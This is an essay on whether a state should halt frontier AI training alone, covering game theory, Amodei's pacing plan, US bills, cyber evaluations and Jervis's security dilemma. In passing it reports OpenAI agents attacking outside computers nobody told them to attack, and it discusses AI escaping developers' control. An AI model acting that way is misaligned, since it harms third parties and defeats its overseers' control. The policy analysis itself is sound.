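# Unilateral restraint and national security in a moratorium on frontier AI training

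## The dispute over one country stopping first

A moratorium on frontier AI training is a temporary halt to training AI systems that would match or exceed the best existing ones. Supporters argue that developers are building systems they do not know how to control, and that a halt would allow time for research and lawmaking. The White House and some AI executives have objected that if the United States stopped and China did not, China would build the same systems and the United States would have given up a lead on which its security depends.

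### What a moratorium would stop

A developer trains a model by running very large amounts of text, code and images through it and adjusting its billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 of these operations. A leading AI chip from 2023 can perform about 10^15 per second, so at full speed one chip would take more than 300 years to reach that threshold, and 10,000 chips would take about twelve days.

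The largest training runs are now well above the EU's figure because developers have found that capability rises fairly predictably with the computing power ("compute") they use, a pattern they call scaling laws. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes compute as the most important ingredient in developing frontier models. Arguments about a halt therefore quickly turn to chips and data centres.

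The frontier also moves. In March 2023 the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The laboratories carried on, and ordinary commercial models have long since passed GPT-4.

People who talk about slowing AI down may mean different policies, which would affect a rival differently. A *halt* stops all frontier training for a time, while existing models stay in use. *Pacing* means running frontier development below its maximum speed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his proposal, developers would take the time they need to make a model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

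Under a *delay of release*, a developer finishes a model but keeps it from customers. The Decoder reported that Amodei has asked for a government agency that could block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risk, much as American aviation regulators inspect an aircraft before it enters service. A developer whose release is blocked loses sales but can still use the model internally, including to build the next one, so a delay of release gives away little of a country's technical lead.

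Any of these policies can bind one country or several. Restraint is *unilateral* when one state adopts it without the same commitment from its rivals, *matched* when the rivals make that commitment too, and *verified* when each can check that the others are keeping theirs. A law that bound every American developer would be matched among those companies but unilateral among states.

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a draft bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, records in its findings that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had paused too. It also records that Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Both statements are about restraint that others match, and neither man has offered to have his country stop first.

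### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Much of the dispute's vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The *players* are the parties who choose. A *payoff* is a number for how much a player values an outcome, counting everything the player cares about. For example, suppose two petrol stations on the same road, A and B, each decide overnight whether to hold or cut their price. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

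| | B holds its price | B cuts its price |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds its price** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A cuts its price** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds, A gets 3 by holding and 4 by cutting, because cutting takes some of B's customers. If B cuts, A gets 1 by holding and 2 by cutting. A does better by cutting either way, so cutting is A's *dominant strategy*, a choice that gives a player more than any alternative, whatever the others do. B faces the same payoffs, so both cut and earn 2 each, though both would have earned 3 if they had held.

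Both stations cutting is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its choice alone. A station that went back to its old price while the other kept its lower price would fall from 2 to 1. Both holding is not an equilibrium, because either station could move from 3 to 4 by cutting. Economists call a game with this order of payoffs a *prisoner's dilemma*, and they call the payoff of 1 for holding while the other cuts the *sucker's payoff*.

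Many games have no dominant strategy. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road do well if both keep left and equally well if both keep right. That game has two equilibria, and each driver's best choice depends on what the other seems likely to do. We therefore need to know the order of the payoffs before we can say what a sensible player would choose. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the prisoner's dilemma to the AI companies. Whether it also fits two states deciding about frontier training depends on how each government ranks the four possible outcomes, particularly whether it would prefer racing alone to both stopping.

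### The calls for restraint

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI vastly more capable than humans. The AI Safety Newsletter counted over 50,000 signatures. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the first names the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

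Unlike a moratorium on frontier training, a ban of this kind would let developers keep training better models until they neared the forbidden point. It also has conditions for lifting it but no end date. The signatories do not say which country should stop first.

Senator Bernie Sanders has backed two proposals under which the United States would stop first. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that would impose a moratorium on building or upgrading AI data centres, where developers train and run their models. The moratorium would last until Congress passes laws on safety review, jobs and the effects on local communities, and expressly ends it. The bill would cap the growth of American computing power but leave frontier training legal, so training would continue in existing data centres.

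The same bill would forbid exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running models at scale, to any country without comparable laws. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), claimed that this would "stop a global race". How far the ban slowed those countries would depend on what chips they could make or buy elsewhere.

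The second proposal would restrict training directly. On 3 September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a review process in place, and would ban superintelligence permanently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence far more broadly than Bloomberg did, including any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Individuals who evaded the pause could face up to 20 years in prison. The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. The American pause would not wait for those agreements. Of the 2025 and 2026 proposals described here, this one comes closest to unilateral restraint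 in the strict sense.

Staff at the leading AI companies asked for something much more cautious. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 of them published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Automated AI development here means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. The signatories wanted the tools ready for use "if it ever becomes necessary", in Fortune's (2026) paraphrase. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

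### Amodei's plan and what it says of China

By September Amodei thought it was time to slow development, at least slightly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers that nobody had told them to attack. He had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He now argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers use the time for safety research.

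His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic committed to do without waiting for others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

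According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Amodei sets out four levels of possible agreement with China, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level below the full pause is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which he models on SALT, the Cold War talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missile forces.

Amodei's essay is also a plan for keeping the United States ahead of China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wants Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" and to act against smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad. He also wants a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what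 to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down. His answer is for the United States to slow down no more than its lead allows and to widen that lead. The New Indian Express columnist sees an unresolved tension in asking a country to slow down and pull further ahead at the same time.

### The replies from Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected the idea on 14 September. "We're leading China in AI," he said, and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* reported the remark and his complaint that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express. Some commentators sided with the President, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan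 is a gift to China*, although Amodei had asked for tighter chip controls as well as pacing.

American critics of the essay read its plan as a concession to China, but Beijing saw it as an attempt at containment. An editorial in the Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its true aim was to hold back China's AI and shut the country out of global AI governance. China's commerce ministry also responded, and Stan summarized Beijing's position as an accusation that Amodei had written a Cold War script.

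Amodei's own wording may have contributed. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci argued that a government is unlikely to negotiate after an American executive has called it a "grave danger" and "militarily existential". Falcucci allowed that the case for export controls might be sound, but objected to leading with it in an invitation to cooperate.

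In November, Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes American legislation, including speed limits on AI that builds its own successors. In it he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that if he came to believe they could not, Anthropic would stop.

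Only the first of those reasons depends on what China does. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, took it to refer to an American pause that China did not join, and asked Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would, he objects only to stopping alone. Otherwise, his objection has to rest on the other two reasons, whatever China does. The same question applies to anyone who cites China as a reason against a moratorium.

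### The argument in five premises

Trump, Bessent and Amodei draw different policies from their worry about China, but a common argument against stopping alone runs beneath them. It has five premises. Put from the side of the state that is considering a halt, they are:

1. **Frontier capability gives a state power.** The best AI systems bring military, economic or political strength that weaker systems do not. Anthropic makes a version of this claim when it writes that the countries that lead in AI can shape the rules and norms that govern it. If the claim is false, a state that loses its lead loses sales and prestige and not much security.
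2. **The rival will not stop because we do.** China would keep training whatever the United States did, or would train harder. If an American halt moved China to halt as well, nobody would be left alone.
3. **The rival would overtake us while the gap matters.** The follower would draw level and pass before the halt ended, and at a time when being ahead still counted. A short halt by a country with a long lead might leave it in front throughout.
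4. **The rival could use its lead against us.** It could turn better models into coercion, espionage or victory in war, and the state that had stopped could not fend this off by other means. A lead that the rival could not use in this way would be unwelcome without being dangerous.
5. **No agreement can be trusted to prevent this.** The two states could not replace the lone halt with a joint one that each believed the other would keep. If they could, the state that stopped first might bring its rival in before the lead was gone.

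The argument that a state should not stop alone depends on all five premises, so someone who rejects any one of them can reject the argument. People can also accept the conclusion while doubting a premise. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts more than he shows about the danger of a Chinese lead. He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

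Amodei holds the fifth premise only weakly, since he thinks some agreements with China are worth trying. The argument also applies less to pacing than to a halt, because a leader that only slows down may keep part of its lead. All five premises concern the downsides of stopping, so a government that accepts them all still has to compare those downsides with the risks of continuing.

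## Why governments treat frontier AI as a source of national power

American policy already assumes that frontier AI capability gives a state power. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will "reap broad economic and military benefits". The consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) quotes this line with approval. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI as AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every kind of mental work.

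People who stood to gain have promoted the belief that frontier AI is a source of national power. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that a group of technology executives, investors and foundations appears to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Their influence does not settle whether the belief is true, which depends on how a better model would make a state stronger.

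### Routes from a better model to a stronger state

Frontier AI adds to national power most directly through hacking and cyber defence. Armies, banks and power grids depend on software with flaws, some of which let an outsider read data or take control. A model that finds these flaws quickly can help a state break into a rival's networks and repair its own.

Better models could also help intelligence agencies make sense of what they collect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the possibility that AI analysis could reveal where a rival keeps its warheads, long-range missiles and nuclear submarines. A first strike would then carry less risk of retaliation. Agencies rarely publish such results, so outsiders cannot tell how close AI is to doing this.

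AI could make each attempt at a problem in weapons research much cheaper. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that trying ten thousand solutions to a hard scientific problem has almost always cost too much. Suppose a human team solves a problem one time in ten at $10 million per attempt, while an AI system solves it one time in a thousand at $1,000 per attempt. The expected cost of a solution is $100 million for the humans and $1 million for the AI. This advantage depends on someone being able to check each answer cheaply, so AI would help less with a weapon that engineers have to build and fire to learn whether it works.

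Economic output matters because it pays for everything else a state does. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) lists it with diplomacy, information and military force as an instrument of national power, and predicts that countries that control their own AI will have an advantage over those that depend on foreign suppliers. A model adds to output only when firms use it, so the economic gain depends on adoption as well as the model's quality.

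Finally, a better model can help its developers build the next one, so a small lead might grow much larger. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) raises this possibility for the United States. A state that halted training would also lose this compounding benefit.

### What the cyber evaluations found

Cyber capability offers the best evidence, because testers can give a model a network to attack and measure how far it gets. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" for these tests. A full attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that humans would need 20 hours to complete it.

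Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The institute's follow-up, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6. With ten attempts each, the difference between three and six could be due to chance. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, built around industrial control systems.

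These networks were easier targets than many real ones. The testers had already given the models access, nobody was defending the networks, and the tests did not penalize models for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself, but is not sure whether it can attack well-defended ones.

The institute also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length grows by a factor of about 2.4 in six months, so a state six months behind would have models that were reliable only on tasks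 about two-fifths as long. The estimate is rough, because only six of the institute's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solve nearly all of them.

OpenAI's evidence concerns better-protected targets. On 1 September 2026, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company gave its GPT-6 Astra model a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety rules. OpenAI had rated earlier models no higher than "High". A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of these conditions:

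- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when a person gives it only a general goal.

In tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a file. It also found a way for an ordinary user of a well-protected operating system to gain full control of the machine. In a separate test on 20 recently disclosed browser flaws, it found and used two more that nobody had reported.

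OpenAI was judging its own product, and a reputation for power can help sell a model. But the rating also had drawbacks for OpenAI, which delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. The expert tests OpenAI describes cover one browser and one operating system, which is a narrow basis for a claim about many critical systems. Together with the British results, these tests show that models can break strong software and carry out long attacks on weak networks, but they don't include a long campaign by a model against a defended military network.

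A model can also matter to a state before anyone can buy it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not the company plans to release it. A government that could use such a model inside the laboratory would gain much of its cyber value without a public release.

### Why a state without the model may lack the defence

Attackers and defenders look for the same software flaws. A defender that finds a flaw first can repair it, but if an attacker finds it first, the attacker can break in, and the defender may not know the flaw exists. A state whose best model misses flaws that a rival's model finds is exposed to attacks through those flaws, however carefully its staff install updates.

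A government without a leading AI model may not be able to get access to another country's. OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first, then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work by mistake. An American company therefore decides which defenders get the tool, and a foreign government cannot count on being among them.

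The disadvantage is only partial, because once a flaw is fixed, users in every country can install the update. OpenAI said it was reporting the two previously unknown flaws from its browser test to the software's maintainers. Such updates do not help with flaws that the finder keeps secret, or with software that only one country uses, such as its military systems. Ordinary precautions such as access controls and logging still help. Experts disagree about whether AI will favour attackers or defenders overall.

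A state that halted frontier training could still use its existing models to search its own software for security flaws. The danger is that a rival could train a better model during the halt and find flaws the older models had missed.

### The case for a decisive lead

Some writers expect AI to give its owner much more than a serious advantage in hacking. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a technological and material lead large enough to allow complete world domination. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the result as a move from anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, to hierarchy.

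*Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) summarises Bostrom's argument that the same lead produces a larger difference in capability when AI improves faster. Leading projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If two projects follow the same path six months apart and capability doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. The leader could then reach superintelligence while the follower was far behind, and use it to prevent anyone else from catching up.

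Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned this into an argument about the United States and China in *Situational Awareness* (2024). His case runs as follows:

1. Superintelligence would provide the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, working day and night.
2. They would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.
3. A lead of one to three years in AI would then be worth decades in weapons. In the Gulf War of 1991, he writes, a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31.
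4. Robot factories would build the new weapons in enormous numbers.
5. The leader could find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces, or intercept whatever the rival launched.

The Gulf War comparison supports the case for a long lead better than the case for a short one. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal speed, so a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of normal progress, as Aschenbrenner says, but a six-month lead would equal only five. For a six-month lead to match the coalition's, military research would have to run at 40 times its normal speed or more. Aschenbrenner thinks "mere months" could be enough if AI systems rapidly improved themselves, since the first superintelligent systems might disable a rival's forces by hacking. That would differ from the Gulf War, where the coalition fought with weapons it had already built and trained with.

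### Doubts that the lead would decide

Nuclear weapons make the last step especially hard. A state that attacked a nuclear power would have to reduce the expected retaliation to a level it could bear, and *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that this would take several demanding technical achievements at once. Aschenbrenner supports his case for missile defence with Iran's attack on Israel, in which defenders reportedly intercepted 99 per cent of 300 missiles, but at that rate three of 300 nuclear warheads would get through.

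Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any single advance in AI would produce domination. Progress may be gradual, so that if capability is pictured as a series of numbered levels, a state at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. People who favour racing seem to assume instead that there is a level at which AI defeats everyone below it, including a rival just one level behind. If progress is gradual, the leader would need a very large lead to dominate, and the follower could reduce that lead by copying or stealing models. A follower that expected to lose everything might also sabotage the leader's data centres.

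They add that very fast progress makes loss of control more likely, meaning that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can correct them. Neither state would then have the advantage. They consider none of these points conclusive. For instance, developers might secure their models against theft, and more efficient training methods could let a leader widen its lead quickly.

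Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a related objection to Bostrom in a reply that KatjaGrace published with her summary. He argued that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The objection is weaker for states, because a country that produces a quarter of world output would only need to triple its output to match all other countries combined, if their output stayed the same.

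A lead of a few months would therefore give a decisive advantage only if AI improved extremely fast and the leader kept control of it, protected it from theft, and used it to overcome nuclear deterrence. Each of these conditions is uncertain. Such an advantage is possible, but cyber results against undefended networks are weak evidence for it.

### Power through widespread use

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks those who seek a decisive breakthrough misunderstand how technology makes countries powerful. He treats AI as a *general-purpose technology*, like electricity, whose benefits come from use across many industries. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he describes the competition as a "diffusion marathon", where diffusion means the spread of AI through an economy, and contrasts it with a sprint to AGI.

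Ding draws his evidence from earlier industrial revolutions. In the Stanford HAI interview *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI* (2022), he discusses machine tools between 1870 and 1914. Britain, France and Germany were more scientifically advanced and made very sophisticated tools, but American factories adopted machine tools across more industries, partly because new universities and technical institutes trained many more mechanical engineers and connected them with employers. Ding credits this wider use with making the United States the leading economic power.

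In the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding says that electricity did not raise American productivity until four decades after the first dynamo. If AI follows the same pattern, a lead of a few months in model quality will have little effect on the balance of economic power for a long time.

People who think using AI matters more than inventing it still disagree about who is winning. In his Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) argued that China's weakness in spreading technology leaves it far from being a scientific superpower. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026), however, says that China may be years ahead in using AI in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals.

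Ding's history is a good guide to AI's effect on economic output but a poor guide to its effect on hacking. A factory may need new machinery and retrained workers before AI makes it more productive, whereas an intelligence agency can use a better hacking model with the specialists it already has. Similarly, only a few laboratories need to adopt AI for it to speed up AI research. Military strength in general lies somewhere between these cases. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre list national security organisations' adoption of AI as a separate contest from invention, since a state can own the best model and fail to use it well.

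Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, measures success by the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. On that measure, a state that moves somewhat more slowly and avoids a disaster could do better than a faster state that suffers one.

### What a one-year halt would cost

How much power a country would lose through a moratorium depends heavily on where that power comes from, which is disputed. If country A leads country B by six months and halts frontier training for a year while B continues at its usual speed, B catches up after six months and is six months ahead at the end of the year.

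If a six-month lead can be decisive, it must become so only once models pass some threshold of capability, because otherwise A would already dominate B. If B crosses that threshold while it holds the lead it gained from A's halt, A loses its ability to defend its independence and cannot regain it by working with older models. But if the threshold is still many years away, A resumes training from six months behind and has time to recover. How much the halt harms A depends on how close the threshold is, which nobody knows.

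Now suppose that power depends mostly on how widely a country uses the models it has. A simple measure of power is then the quality of a country's models multiplied by the share of suitable work that uses them. To show the trade-off with invented figures, let A's models start at 100 and B's at 90, let a year of frontier training add 20 points, and let both countries raise use from 10 to 15 per cent of suitable work during that year.

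| After one year | Model quality | Share of work using AI | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no halt | 120 | 15% | 18 |
| A, with halt | 100 | 15% | 15 |
| A, with halt and wider use | 100 | 17% | 17 |
| B | 110 | 15% | 16.5 |

The halt reduces A's gain from AI by a sixth and puts B slightly ahead. A can move ahead of B by raising its use of AI another two percentage points, unless B does the same. A can also resume training after the halt, so the loss is more like a period of slower growth than a defeat.

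If national power comes from widespread use of AI, the data-centre bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez could weaken the United States more than a halt to frontier training would, because firms could run out of computing power for the models they already have.

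## What it means for restraint to be exploited or punished

In the invented example above, country B moved ahead of country A during A's halt by carrying on as before. Critics of a moratorium often say then that the rival has "exploited" the halt, or that the world "punishes" restraint. Those words cover several different harms, some much less likely than others, and a government would guard against each in a different way.

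### Loss, exploitation and coercion

*Relative loss* is how far a state falls relative to a rival when it stops and the rival keeps its old pace. In the earlier example, A's models stayed at 100 during the halt while B's rose from 90 to 110, so A went from 10 points ahead to 10 behind even though B did nothing in response to the halt.

*Exploitation* is what the rival gains by changing its behaviour because of the halt. B might hire researchers that A's laboratories no longer need, win customers who want a newer model than A can sell, or spend more because it now has a chance to take the lead. If these changes take B to 120 instead of 110, the extra 10 points are exploitation. Measuring it requires comparing what B does with what B would have done without the halt, which nobody can observe.

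Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, uses "exploited" more broadly, for any case in which one side cooperates and the other does not. By that definition, A's relative loss already counts as exploitation. The narrower sense is more useful here because a rival that merely carries on as before calls for different precautions than one that actively takes advantage of A's restraint.

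*Coercion* means using the resulting gap to extract concessions. B might threaten to shut down A's power grid unless A drops a tariff or abandons an ally. This works only if A believes that B can carry out the threat and will hold back if A gives in. Cyber threats are hard to make credible because B may have to show that it can get in, which helps A find and fix the flaw. Jervis also notes that forcing a state to give something up is harder than deterring it from taking something. A ten-point gap therefore gives B an opportunity to try coercion but does not guarantee that it will succeed.

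A can limit its relative loss by keeping the halt short. It could limit exploitation by paying its idle researchers to work on safety at home. Whether A can be coerced depends on its defences and deterrents, which it can strengthen while its training is stopped.

### Who would punish a state for stopping

In game theory, *punishment* is harm that one player does to another in response to the other's action, usually a defection. One of the two petrol stations described earlier could promise to hold its price as long as the other does, and to lower it for a month if the other cuts. The month of low prices would hurt both stations, but the threat might keep the other from cutting.

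"Restraint is punished" reverses this, because the penalty falls on the player who cooperated. The phrase is literally true only if somebody makes A worse off because it stopped, and would have left A alone if it had raced. A's rival, B, is an unlikely candidate, because it benefits from A's halt and has no reason to discourage one. Jervis observes that when a large power retreats, others may take this as weakness and attack, whereas they would see a small power's retreat as normal. Even then, the attacker is seizing an opportunity and has no interest in teaching A to race.

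Markets are a more plausible source of punishment. If a company stopped training, investors might sell their shares and customers might leave. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI are both trying to dominate the market before they list their shares. It compares their situation to that of Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max because it was under pressure to catch up with Airbus. A national halt would remove the pressure from domestic competitors, since they would all stop too, but foreign competitors could still take customers.

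A halt could also damage a government's alliances. Jervis describes strategists who wanted the United States to match every Soviet missile build-up, even if it could already retaliate against any attack, because other countries might otherwise think it had abandoned the competition. Allies who thought this of a government that halted AI training might buy their models from B or seek their own arrangements with it. Jervis replied that other countries formed their view of the nuclear balance largely from the American debate, so American officials could change that view by explaining why extra missiles did not matter. A government that halted training could likewise try to explain to its allies why a gap with B did not matter, though they would have little reason to believe it if the gap did matter.

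Politicians have most reason to fear punishment from voters. If a president stopped training and China then announced a better model, the president would have to answer for it at the next election. Qi (2026) reported in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, has said a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge over China. But voters could equally punish a government that raced and caused a disaster.

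### The security dilemma

A rival that has no wish to exploit or coerce anyone may still refuse to stop training frontier AI. The political scientist John Herz described the reason, which he called the security dilemma, in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that live side by side with no authority above them fear attack, so each acquires power to escape the power of the others. This makes the others less secure, so they arm in turn, in what Herz called a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation".

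In Jervis's version, a *security dilemma* exists when the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Not all defenses do this. Bars on a house's windows, for example, don't threaten the neighbors. But before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, and the same ships could raid any coast or cut off any country's trade. German colonies and merchant ships were vulnerable to the Royal Navy whatever Britain intended. Frontier training creates a similar problem, because a model that American agencies use to find flaws in their own software could also find flaws in China's.

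Fear of the other side can also lead officials to overlook the cooperative option. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Russia built a line and Britain did not, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and its position would be no better or worse than before. The memorandum therefore favoured building. It left out the possibility that neither side would build, which Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. Comparing only "we race" with "we stop and China continues" similarly leaves out the possibility that both stop.

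For Jervis, the strongest force behind the dilemma is what a state stands to lose if it cooperates alone. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could ignore trouble on the Continent until an aggressor had shown its intentions, because it was an island. Austria had strong powers on its borders and could not safely wait.

American officials disagreed over whether to rush the development of the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters said that if the Russians got the bomb first, catastrophe was "all but certain". The dispute over a moratorium likewise depends on how dangerous it would be for a rival to lead for a while.

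### Jervis's four worlds

According to Jervis, two conditions largely determine how severe the security dilemma is. One is the *offence-defence balance*, which favours offence when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own.

One way to judge the balance between offence and defence is by how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. Suppose it must spend a third of a dollar, and B adds $9 billion. A offsets this with $3 billion. If B treats A's new forces as a threat, it adds another $1 billion, and the increases keep shrinking until the two have spent a total of $13.5 billion. If each dollar instead takes three dollars to offset, A must answer B's $9 billion with $27 billion, B then needs $81 billion, and the race stops only when one of them runs out of money. An advantage for offence also gives each side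 a reason to strike first in a crisis.

Jervis's other condition is *distinguishability*, or whether states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. If they can, peaceful states can recognise each other, aggressors give warning by building weapons for attack, and governments can agree to ban those weapons. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, doubted that anyone could make the distinction. He said a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that practical people could recognise the clear cases even without a fine line between them. A fortress, for example, cannot cross a border, although it can shelter an army that later invades.

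The two conditions together produce four possible worlds:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous. States cannot protect themselves without threatening others, and striking first pays. | There is a security dilemma, but states can often find policies that keep them all safe. |
| **States can tell them apart** | There is no security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states get a warning. | Doubly stable. States can protect themselves without threatening others, and aggression rarely pays. |

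Jervis thinks that Europe before 1914 resembled the doubly dangerous world, and that most of history has been closest to the world in which defence has the advantage but looks like attack. He treats nuclear deterrence as equivalent to an advantage for defence because, although nobody can block the missiles, an attacker can expect to be destroyed in return.

### Where frontier training fits

Attack and defence are hard to tell apart in frontier training. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that the same model can go from writing a legal brief to drafting a phishing campaign within hours, and that an inspector would find no change in what the state owned. (They disclose that an AI model largely wrote this part of their article.) Rivals watching a training run from outside could not tell whether the state behind it wanted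 protection or domination.

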